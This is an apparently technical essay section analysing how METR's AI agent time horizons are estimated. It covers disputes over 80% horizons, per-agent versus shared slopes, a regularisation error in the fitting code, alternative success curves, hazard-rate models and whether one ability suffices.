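The horizon is calculated for a new task from a new family, so the calculation includes both parts of the variance. If agents had already tried other tasks in the family, an analyst would know something about the family's difficulty and could make a narrower prediction. For example, an agent's results on earlier crosswords, together with its horizon, would help predict how it will do on another crossword.

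### Moss's claim about 80% horizons

In February 2026, Moss argued that METR's published 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. He reasoned that METR's fit has no term for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, so its horizons must describe a task of typical difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's model gave 21 minutes for a typical task but 0.8 minutes when averaged over all tasks. His averaged figure for the best agents was about six minutes. He thought this sounded short, since AI models often complete longer tasks in one attempt, but he was willing to believe it because they usually need a few more attempts to get the details right.

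Thomas Kwa of METR replied in the comments that the standard fit is closer to the averaged curve. To estimate success at one hour, the fit uses every run at every one-hour task, including the unusually hard ones. METR never calculates the average difficulty of one-hour tasks, so it cannot find the typical success rate. Barry made the same argument, pointing out that a model with an explicit random term must average over that term to get a horizon, whereas in METR's fit the differences in difficulty already affect the slope.

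Kwa compared three figures for the last agent on Moss's chart, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5:

| Estimate | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Moss, typical task | about 110 minutes |
| METR, published | 42 minutes |
| Moss, averaged over tasks | about 5 minutes |

Kwa expected a different order, with METR's 80% horizon the shortest, the averaged figure longer, and the typical figure the longest. He said that errors in the human times and real differences in difficulty both flatten METR's curve. Correcting the errors should lengthen the horizon and give the averaged figure. Removing the differences in difficulty as well should lengthen it further and give the typical figure. Kwa did not know why Moss's averaged figure was so low.

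The flattening formula supports part of this argument. METR's average slope is about 0.87, which gives an 80% horizon of h/4.9. If that slope already reflects a spread of s = 1.5, the conditional slope is about 1.36 and the typical 80% horizon is h/2.8. METR's 80% horizons should then be shorter than Moss's typical ones, and they are for both agents.

Barry suggested that Moss's averaged figure is low partly because Moss used a single spread for all tasks, including those whose human times are only estimates, so the spread also includes the errors in those estimates. Moss agreed that this could explain shorter 80% horizons. But it probably explains only a small part of the gap. A factor of 4.7 corresponds to a variance of 2.4 in log human time, and the average variance of the errors in TH1.1 is about 0.45 by the rough calculation in the previous section. Subtracting the error variance would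 reduce the factor only to about 4.

Even the full spread seems too small to produce the 22-fold gap between Moss's two figures for Claude Opus 4.5. If difficulties are normally distributed and all tasks share one slope, a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation can make the averaged 80% horizon at most 3.7 times shorter than the typical one, however steep the conditional curve is. In Moss's model, though, each task has its own slope, and Barry notes that an analyst must average over those slopes too. Tasks with very shallow slopes would lower the averaged success rate on short tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

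Barry had built a model that also averages over difficulty. Using data from the older suite, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest recent agents. He thought his selection of data contributed to the increase, because his 50% horizons were often longer too, and most of the differences were within the margins of error. He calculated horizons only from tasks with human timings, while Moss used all the tasks.

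In the comments, Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say that METR's approach describes typical tasks. He still doubted that it captures the average, because it does not integrate over a random term, and thought it might measure something else. He later updated the post with newer data and charts of both success curves. The claim that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude remains in the title and summary, and the explanation he withdrew remains in the summary.

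His distinction between typical and averaged success remains useful, as does his finding that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Moss, Kwa and Barry agree that the averaged horizon is the one to report. The claim that METR's 80% horizon is ten times too long is much weaker. Barry's note for METR allows a more direct check, because one of his methods estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic curve or a distribution of difficulties. For Claude Opus 4.6, his results imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by this method, compared with about 70 minutes from the standard fit. The method smooths the data heavily, so the 67-minute figure is rough, but it estimates averaged success directly and gives no sign of a tenfold error.

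If Moss's averaged figures were right, forecast dates would be later but the rate of growth would not change, because the figures shorten every agent's 80% horizon by a similar factor. Assuming a steady exponential trend, his average forecast for when agents reach an 80% horizon of one month moves from February 2029 for typical tasks to October 2030 for the average over all tasks.

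## One slope for each agent or one for all

On TH1.1, METR gives each agent its own slope, so success rates can fall faster with task length for some agents than for others. One agent might solve nearly every task up to a certain length and few beyond it, while another fails some short tasks but completes some very long ones.

### When the ranking depends on the tasks

Suppose agent A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and agent B has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1.0.

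| Human time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 82% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 77% |
| 76 minutes | 57% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 17% |

A's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and B's is 25, so B ranks first on a chart of 80% horizons, even though A ranks first at 50%.

METR's data contain a milder case. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, gives slopes that convert to 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On the older suite, Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon, at 4.8 hours against about 2.7. But with these slopes, its 80% horizon is about 27 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 31. The gap at 80% is far too small to rank the two agents with confidence.

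A shared slope rules out such reversals. Subtracting one agent's log-odds from another's on the same task gives

β(log h_A − log t) − β(log h_B − log t) = β log(h_A / h_B)

If all agents share one slope, the ratio of two agents' odds of success doesn't depend on the task's length. If the slope is 0.8 and one agent's horizon is twice the other's, the stronger agent's odds are 1.74 times the weaker agent's on every task. An analyst could compare the two on short tasks alone or long tasks alone and expect the same ratio, apart from chance. Rasch called this independence from the choice of items "specific objectivity" and thought it was essential to measurement.

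With separate slopes, the difference between the agents' log-odds includes a term in log t, so which agent does better depends on task length. B would have the higher success rate on a suite of half-hour tasks, and A on a suite of eight-hour tasks.

Fitting a separate slope for each agent can also shorten an agent's horizon when its results improve. Suppose a suite has only four-minute and four-hour tasks, and an agent succeeds at 95% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. The curve through those two points has a slope of 0.62 and a 50% horizon of 7.7 hours. If the agent improved to 99% on the short tasks and stayed at 60% on the long ones, the slope would rise to 1.02 and the horizon would fall to 5.9 hours. When the slope is fixed, extra successes can only lengthen the horizon.

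### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not choose the curve by maximum likelihood alone. As Barry explains in his note for METR, it maximised

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The last term penalises steep slopes, so the fitted curve was slightly flatter than the one that best fit the data. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it when a model has so many coefficients that some would fit noise. Here it pulled each slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success. Barry saw no good reason to do this.

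The penalty applied to the slope but not to the curve's overall height. The fitted curve still had to match the agent's average success rate, so flattening it roughly tilted it around a point somewhere in the middle of the data. A strong agent succeeds more than half the time at that point, so its curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and flattening moves the crossing to even longer tasks. For a weak agent, the crossing is at a shorter task length than that point, and flattening shortens it further.

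As an illustration, suppose both curves tilt around 30 minutes, where the strong agent's log-odds are 1 and the weak agent's are −1. Lowering the slope by a tenth has these effects:

| Agent and horizon | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, 50% | 105 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Weak agent, 50% | 8.6 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Strong agent, 80% | 18.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Weak agent, 80% | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

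Barry reports the same pattern in the real fits. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong agents, lowered those of weak ones and made little difference to those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting it cut recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier agents' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more. METR left the penalty in the code because that was simpler, but made it negligible by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000.

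In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that the trend in horizons was not sensitive to it. An error can distort individual horizons without changing the trend, however. The strongest agents' horizons, which depend on a few very long tasks, have since become more sensitive to choices such as the penalty's strength.

### Evidence for a common slope

After the error, Barry thought that pulling slopes towards zero made little sense but that pulling them towards their average might help, since an extreme slope may be partly due to chance. Predictions on unseen task families kept improving as he strengthened the pull, so he included the limiting case, in which all agents have the same slope, in his main comparison.

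For every pair of agent and task family, he removed that agent's runs on that family, fitted the curve to the remaining data and predicted the missing results. The common slope gave better predictions than METR's standard fit and all the other curve shapes he tried, on both squared error and log-likelihood.

The test may have favoured the common slope a little. Barry removed a family's runs for only one agent at a time, so other agents' results on that family could still influence the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by removing each family for all agents at once. The common slope did worse on only one of their 12 metrics, the score for horizons near 50% with every task weighted equally. Both tests use METR's tasks and many of the same agents, so the second is a stricter check of the first rather than independent evidence.

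The tests show that the differences between agents' slopes are too small, or too hard to measure with TH1.1, for separate slopes to improve predictions. The true slopes may still differ. Suppose they typically differ from their average by 0.1, while each agent's estimated slope is typically off by 0.2. The average is then a better guess of each agent's slope than the agent's own estimate. Errors of this kind are likely because each estimate rests on only about 80 task families.

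If every agent had the same slope, each agent's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and both horizons would double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues estimated doubling times of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. This near match also suggests that slopes did not drift much, on average, between 2019 and early 2025.

The choice has a large effect on the strongest agent in Barry's data. His results imply that a common slope of about 0.84 gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12, and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours instead of 1.2. The 8.4-hour estimate is still inside METR's confidence interval. A common slope also makes a chart of 80% horizons redundant, because every agent's 80% horizon is then the same fraction of its 50% horizon. If one agent were unusually erratic on easy tasks, neither chart would show it.

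A slope that agents share on METR's tasks may not hold for other kinds of work. In its comparison of domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the AI models had slopes below about 0.36 in natural logarithms. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, which METR considered too weak a relationship for a meaningful horizon.

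### A slope for each task

The two-parameter model puts the slope on the task instead of the agent. Consider two tasks that are both as hard as a typical one-hour task, one with a slope of 0.4 and the other with a slope of 1.6. An agent with a 30-minute horizon and an agent with a two-hour horizon would have these success rates:

| Slope of the task | 30-minute horizon | Two-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
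| 0.4 | 43% | 57% |
| 1.6 | 25% | 75% |

The agent with the longer horizon does better on both tasks, though by very different margins. As long as every task's slope is positive, the agents rank in the same order on every task. But the tasks' order of difficulty can differ between agents, so that one task is harder for weak agents and another is harder for strong ones. For a chart that ranks agents, it is more convenient for the tasks' curves to cross than for the agents' curves to cross.

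Task slopes complicate the horizon because nobody knows the slope of a new task in advance. If half of all tasks had a slope of 0.4 and half had a slope of 1.6, with no other differences in difficulty, an agent's success rate averaged over all tasks would reach 80% at its 50% horizon divided by 5.4. An analyst who assumed a common slope of 1 would divide by 4 instead and make the 80% horizon too long.

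Moss's model gives each task its own slope. He suggests letting the slopes vary by agent as well, though he doubts that it would make much difference. Neither Barry nor Nguyen and Fithian compared task slopes with a common slope on unseen task families. In such a test, a new task's slope can't be estimated from its results, because those are what the model is predicting. Task slopes could therefore help only by improving the estimates of the agents' abilities.

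### Reading horizons against the human curve

METR's contractors also fail more often on longer tasks, so an analyst can fit a success curve to their attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives this human curve a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.55. The curve predicts a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks.

The essay argues that a fixed success rate is therefore the wrong standard for human-level performance. An agent could be more reliable than people at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon, because people also fall below 50% on long tasks. The essay proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task length at which the agent is at least as reliable as the contractors. For an agent with a longer 50% horizon and a steeper slope than the human curve, the two curves cross at

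t = h × (h / h_human)^(β_human / (β − β_human))

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes on the older suite, and its curve crosses the human curve at about 4.5 hours. By the essay's estimate, human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period.

The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so the result grows without limit as the agent's slope approaches the human one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Opus 4.5 had one of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The essay warns against reading much into that number, which is very sensitive to the slope. With a slope of 0.61 instead of 0.58, Opus 4.5's curve would cross the human one at about 11 years.

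The human curve is no more reliable. According to Kwa and colleagues, METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. A contractor who expected a task to take too long could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another. Such failures lower the human success rate on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low; they would have expected around eight hours.

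The essay tests a stronger human curve, with a 50% success rate at 16 hours. Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon then falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes. Whether Opus 4.5 beats people at every practical task length or only on tasks of about half an hour or less therefore depends on how hard the contractors are assumed to have tried.

The essay's forecast is less sensitive to the choice of human curve. It uses a hyperbolic fit, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and projects that AI models will overtake the measured human curve at every task length in September 2026. With the stronger human curve, the date moves only to December 2026. But the fit leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by the essay's own account, the statistical case for a hyperbola is sensitive to which models are included.

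A commenter on the essay suspects that Opus 4.5 has a long horizon because it did surprisingly poorly on some much shorter tasks. Failures on easy tasks do flatten an agent's slope, and the essay confirms that Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models. A measure of progress has a serious flaw if it can rise sharply because an agent fails easy tasks.

Each agent's curve describes one agent, but the human curve pools attempts by many people with different skills, which makes it flatter than a typical individual's curve would be. Similar slopes therefore do not show that, as tasks get longer, Opus 4.5 loses reliability at the same rate as a person.

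The essay's figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction, so the penalty had flattened the agents' slopes. If Opus 4.5 kept its 4.8-hour horizon but had the common slope of about 0.84, its curve would cross the measured human curve at about 37 hours.

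## The shape of the success curve

METR's equation assumes that the success rate falls with every increase in task length, approaches 100% on very short tasks and 0% on very long ones, and follows a logistic curve between those limits. An agent can violate one of these assumptions and still satisfy the others. For instance, its success rate might fall steadily with task length but start from 97%, because it sometimes misreads even a trivial instruction.

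### Failures on easy tasks

A logistic curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 should succeed at a three-second task 99.8% of the time. Real agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and maximum likelihood weights these failures heavily.

Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks, and the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gave to the actual results:

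90 × log 0.999 + 10 × log 0.001 = −69.2

A curve that predicted 90% success would get

90 × log 0.9 + 10 × log 0.1 = −32.5

The gap of 36.7 means the results are about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as probable under the second curve. Nearly all of the first curve's log loss comes from the ten failures, at 6.9 each. A failure on a task at the agent's 50% horizon adds only 0.69, so one failure on a very easy task adds as much log loss as ten failures at the horizon.

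The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the curve, which also lengthens a strong agent's 50% horizon. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured the effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95.

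Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially. Barry thinks this is because its horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. A weaker agent fails many of the longer tasks, and those failures constrain the lower half of its curve. He also found that leaving out the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, changed horizons by less than 10%. Much of the distortion therefore probably comes from failures on HCAST tasks of between one and 15 minutes.

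### Ceilings and floors

An analyst can let the curve run between other limits:

p = c + (d − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

Here c is the lowest possible success rate, the floor, and d is the highest, the ceiling. METR's equation sets c to 0 and d to 1. With other limits, h marks the middle of the curve but no longer has to be the 50% horizon. The human time at which the success rate equals p is

t_p = h × ((d − p) / (p − c))^(1/β)

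Barry tried a success probability ceiling of 0.995, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With this ceiling, a single failure can add at most 5.3 to the log loss, whereas the standard curve sets no limit. The ceiling itself moves the 50% horizon by only about 1% when the slope is 0.8. Any larger change comes from the steeper slope it allows.

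Faulty tasks also put a ceiling on the success rate. In METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa writes that if broken or unfair tasks limit every agent to 98% success, every agent's estimated 99% horizon is zero, however capable the agent is.

A floor matters when an agent can guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a floor of c = 0.25. If β = 0.8, the success rate at t = h is 62.5%, and it falls to 50% at 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, times h. The 80% horizon is h/3.5, compared with h/5.7 without a floor. There is no 20% horizon, because guessing alone succeeds 25% of the time.

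The analyst must therefore choose whether to report h or 2.4h. The agent can work out half of the tasks of length h, and it guesses some of the others correctly. Counting correct guesses, it succeeds on half of the tasks of length 2.4h. The value h is closer to what people usually mean by ability, but only 2.4h fits METR's definition of a 50% horizon.

Only some of the SWAA tasks are multiple choice, so a single guessing floor for the whole suite would also be wrong. An agent cannot complete several hours of programming by guessing, so a floor of zero is reasonable for such tasks. Omitting the floor therefore affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose successes were nearly all on very short tasks.

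### Curves that agree at the horizon

Statisticians use the term link function for the function that turns a curve of success rates into a straight line. For the logistic curve, the link function is the log-odds. Barry also tried two curves with other link functions:

| Curve | Quantity that changes in a straight line with log human time |
|---|---|
| Logistic | log(p / (1 − p)) |
| Cauchy | tan(π(p − ½)) |
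| Weibull | log(−log p) |

The Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% very slowly, so it leaves much more room for failures on easy tasks. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and has the formula

p = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets its position and κ its steepness. Unlike the other two, it is not symmetric on a logarithmic time scale, and it falls faster at the long end.

The next table shows an invented agent with a two-hour horizon. The logistic and Cauchy curves have a slope of 0.8, and the Weibull curve has κ = 0.65, which gives all three an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes.

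| Human time | Logistic | Cauchy | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99.8% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 1 minute | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| 21 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 23% | 18% |
| 32 hours | 10% | 13% | 1.5% |

Results on tasks between 20 minutes and two hours could hardly distinguish these curves. But the 99% horizon is 23 seconds on the logistic curve, 11 seconds on the Weibull curve and practically zero on the Cauchy curve. A forecast of when agents will become 99% reliable at some task length therefore depends heavily on which curve is used, and the data near the horizon do not determine which one is right.

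### Barry's comparison of fits

Barry also kept the logistic and Cauchy curves but chose them by squared error instead of likelihood. Squared error penalizes a failure after a predicted success rate of 99.9% about four times as much as one after a prediction of 50%, compared with about ten times under likelihood.

Barry's remaining methods assume no formula for the curve. Local regression fits a line to the half of the data nearest to each task length, giving the closest tasks the most weight. A rolling average takes the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of each length. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never rises. He also fitted a separate monotone spline to each agent.

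For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than the standard fit. Other agents' horizons generally varied less between methods. The table compares four of the fits before and after Barry's correction for errors in the human times. The uncorrected figures for the ceiling and the Weibull curve are calculated from the corrected ones and the percentage changes he reports.

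| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Corrected 50% | Corrected 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours | 85 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours | 74 minutes |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours | 90 minutes |

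The ceiling changed the 50% horizon much less than Barry's experiment with the short tasks did. Opus 4.6 probably fails more than one in 200 easy tasks, in which case a 99.5% ceiling is too high to account for the failures. After the correction, the longest 50% horizon is only 15% longer than the shortest, so errors in the human times affect the result more than the choice among these four curves does.

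On task families left out of the fitting, local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions were about equally accurate, and all were less accurate than the version with a shared slope. The data therefore do not favour the logistic curve over the Weibull curve.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) makes a stronger case for isotonic regression. The method sorts tasks by length and merges neighbouring groups wherever success rises with length. If equal-sized groups have success rates of 90%, 60%, 0% and 40%, it replaces the last two with 20% each. Across 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025, isotonic regression predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve, with a Brier score of 0.1115 against 0.1212 and a log score of 0.368 against 0.376.

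Barry does not list isotonic regression among his better methods. The two tests' results may differ because Barry held out whole task families, while Gulyas describes only five-fold cross-validation. If similar tasks fell into different folds, a flexible curve could have predicted a task's result well because it was fitted to near-copies of that task. Barry's test is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

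The isotonic horizons are still informative about the curve's shape. For an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gulyas finds an 80% horizon of 2.4 minutes and a 50% horizon of 45 minutes, a ratio of 19. For GPT-5 the horizons are 1.1 and 1.8 hours, a ratio of 1.6. Sonnet's large ratio fits the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, because an agent whose success rate slips below 80% at the start of that stretch may not fall below 50% until after it. GPT-5's curve crosses both levels after the flat stretch, where success falls much faster.

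An isotonic curve is a step function, however, so a small change in the data can move its 50% point from one step to another. Gulyas reduces these jumps by taking the median curve from many resampled datasets. He also reports the geometric mean of task length implied by the whole curve. For a complete logistic curve, this mean equals the 50% horizon because the curve is symmetric in log time. For GPT-5's isotonic curve, the mean is 2.6 hours and the 50% horizon is 1.8 hours.

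Kwa recommends a monotone spline to anyone who wants horizons at high success rates and has a large enough benchmark. METR had not used one because the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought", the method had to be easy to understand, and the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Speed also mattered because METR's calculations involve about 300,000 logistic fits. Nguyen and Fithian shared one spline among all agents, which overcomes much of the shortage of data. Their spline improved on straight lines most clearly when they scored horizons at success rates above about 40%.

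### Longer tasks that go better

Success may not always fall as tasks get longer. A piece of work should be at least as hard as its own first half, but the success curve compares different tasks, and the kind of task changes with the length. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that success falls with length because their definition of a horizon needs it. If an agent's success rate fell below 50% at one hour, rose above it at four hours and fell below it again at ten, the agent would have three 50% points.

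At around one minute, the tasks in TH1.1 change from the single steps of SWAA to the small projects of HCAST. If projects are harder for agents for reasons other than length, success should drop suddenly between the two collections. A logistic curve would spread that drop over several doublings of human completion time and be too flat or too steep elsewhere. Moss found a cluster of very short tasks that were unexpectedly easy, which fits this pattern, though he attributes the cluster to uninformative human times.

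The online essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the original data. This pulled the logistic curve below the confidence intervals for success on tasks of 30 minutes to one hour and of one to two hours. The two-to-four-hour group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately limited the model's hacking skills, and that developers could raise their models' scores by training on such contests.

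Six tasks are weak evidence of a real dip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published horizons, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a success rate of about 25% in the middle of the range these six tasks cover. At that rate, if the agent either always or never solves a given task, it would fail all six about one time in six.

Opus 4.6 shows the opposite pattern. Its standard curve predicts a success rate of about 56% on eight-hour tasks. It succeeded in every run on three of the five RE-Bench tasks, all rated at eight hours, and in 86% of runs on a fourth. When Barry removed all the publicly available tasks, including the whole of RE-Bench, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and Barry considers the high scores legitimate. He notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong on optimisation problems, such as those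 in RE-Bench. A few tasks that suit an agent can therefore raise its success rate around one task length, and if that length is near the end of the suite, the logistic fit gives a longer horizon.

### The missing lower half

No task in TH1.1 takes humans longer than 30 hours. Under the standard fit, Opus 4.6 would succeed at 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the part of its curve below 37% lies beyond the data. A curve that dropped to zero at 40 hours would fit the results about as well as one that declined slowly out to tasks that take months.

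The logistic curve hides this gap because it is symmetric in log time. The many short tasks determine how quickly the upper half falls, and the formula gives the lower half the same shape. When Barry added noise to the human times and used local regression, which does not require this symmetry, the curve for Opus 4.6 sometimes never reached 50%.

The longer tasks in TH2 should provide data for the part of the curve where TH1.1 has none. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to diagnostics for the new horizons.

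### Success as survival

Survival analysis suggests that success falls with task length because an attempt can fail at any moment, so longer tasks leave more chances to fail. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. For agents, these are minutes of human time, not the agent's own.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard. Its success rate is then

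p = 2^(−t/h)

and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a task were a chain of subtasks and any one mistake were fatal, which would suggest that agents rarely recover from their errors.

A constant hazard fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the 80% horizon at 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the uncertainty. He judged by eye that the constant-hazard curve fitted the data for six agents about as well as METR's curve did, with one parameter instead of two. He called for a formal comparison.

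Ord noticed that people's success rates did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may be better than AI models at correcting their mistakes, though Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The hazard is constant when the shape parameter κ is 1 and falls during the task when κ is below 1. With κ = 0.65, the hazard per minute roughly halves when the time spent on the task grows eightfold. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as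 a Task Goes On* that agents' hazards fall systematically during a task.

The revision predicts success better. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 6% of eight-hour tasks with a constant hazard but 18% with κ = 0.65, and slopes like METR's also imply that success declines slowly as tasks get longer. A good fit alone does not establish the conclusion about what happens during a task.

### Falling hazards or different tasks

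Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but at each task length, half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have a half-life of eight hours. Its average success rate is 73% on 30-minute tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the 73% would predict 28% at two hours and 0.6% at eight hours. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all successes on long tasks come from those with the longer half-life, even though the hazard stays constant within each task.

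Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved how far it goes, using a model in which an agent's success rate on one task is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

Z is larger for harder tasks and has the same distribution at every task length. Within a task, the hazard rises if the exponent k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. METR observes the curve averaged over Z. Zhao proved that a logistic curve with slope β can arise from any k of at least β, given a suitable distribution of Z. A Weibull curve with shape κ can likewise arise from any k of at least κ.

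A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with falling, constant and rising hazards. All three produce exactly the same curve, so a larger task suite would not distinguish them. A slope above 1 would imply a rising hazard. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet a Weibull fit to the averaged results gave κ = 0.53. So Hamilton's values do not establish that hazards fall within tasks.

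Repeated runs provide the missing information. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that two runs both succeed is

p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k)

This equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long and equally hard for its length. Zhao therefore compares the curve for one success with the curve for two. If the hazard is constant, two runs at one-hour tasks both succeed as often as one run at two-hour tasks. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the model predicts the following on two-hour tasks:

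| k | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | Rising | 50% | 43% |

Runs agree more often when k is high because the tasks must then differ more in difficulty to produce the same flat curve.

Zhao applied the test to METR's runs and estimated 1/k, which is below 1 for a rising hazard. No AI model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so Zhao found no evidence of falling hazards. The estimate for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 was 0.53, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.93. Nine of the ten strongest models on that suite had intervals entirely below 1.

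That result is fragile. When Zhao used only TH1.1 tasks with human timings, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 1. Runs launched together may also share a fault such as a server problem, which would make them agree too often and look like a rising hazard. When Zhao checked this by comparing only runs from different batches, all five leading models on the older suite still had intervals below 1, but only three of the five he could test on TH1.1 did. Random errors in the human times would instead bias the estimate towards a falling hazard.

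Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 would have two possible explanations. Agents' mistakes might compound as they work, or tasks that take people twice as long might be more than twice as hazardous from the start. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they contain each task at only one length. Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points, running agents repeatedly on each version, and deliberately inserting errors in some runs to see whether the agents recover.

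## Whether one ability is enough

METR's fit gives each agent a single ability. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to succeed at two equally difficult tasks, whether they involve repairing a website, breaking a cipher or training a language model. Psychometricians call this assumption unidimensionality.

Some kinds of task can still be harder than others. If every agent finds security tasks as hard as programming tasks four times as long, the security tasks just have a higher difficulty. The assumption fails when the extra difficulty varies from agent to agent. Suppose three agents have these success rates on tasks of equal length:

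| Agent | Programming | Security |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 80% |

A single ability can describe A and B, because both have log-odds of success 1.39 lower in security than in programming. C's log-odds are 1.39 higher in security. C is weaker than A at programming but stronger at security, so we can't rank the two correctly in both areas with a single ability.

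### Testing for a second ability

The easiest test is to correlate the agents' success rates across tasks. A high correlation proves little by itself, because any two agents that succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones will have similar results. The analyst can remove the effect of length by correlating the residuals, which are the observed success rates minus the predicted ones.

Even then, a positive correlation can arise without a second ability. If a task is harder than its length suggests, most agents will do worse on it than predicted. The analyst therefore has to give each task its own difficulty before looking for a second ability, which would appear as groups of tasks where some agents regularly do better than predicted and others regularly do worse.

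Factor analysis looks for groups of tasks with correlated residuals, which are the differences between actual results and the one-ability model's predictions. It summarizes the correlations as a few underlying factors and calculates how much of the variation each one explains. If the largest factor explains clearly more than it would in random data of the same size, one ability is probably not enough. An analyst can also fit models with one, two and three abilities and compare how well they predict results left out of the fitting.

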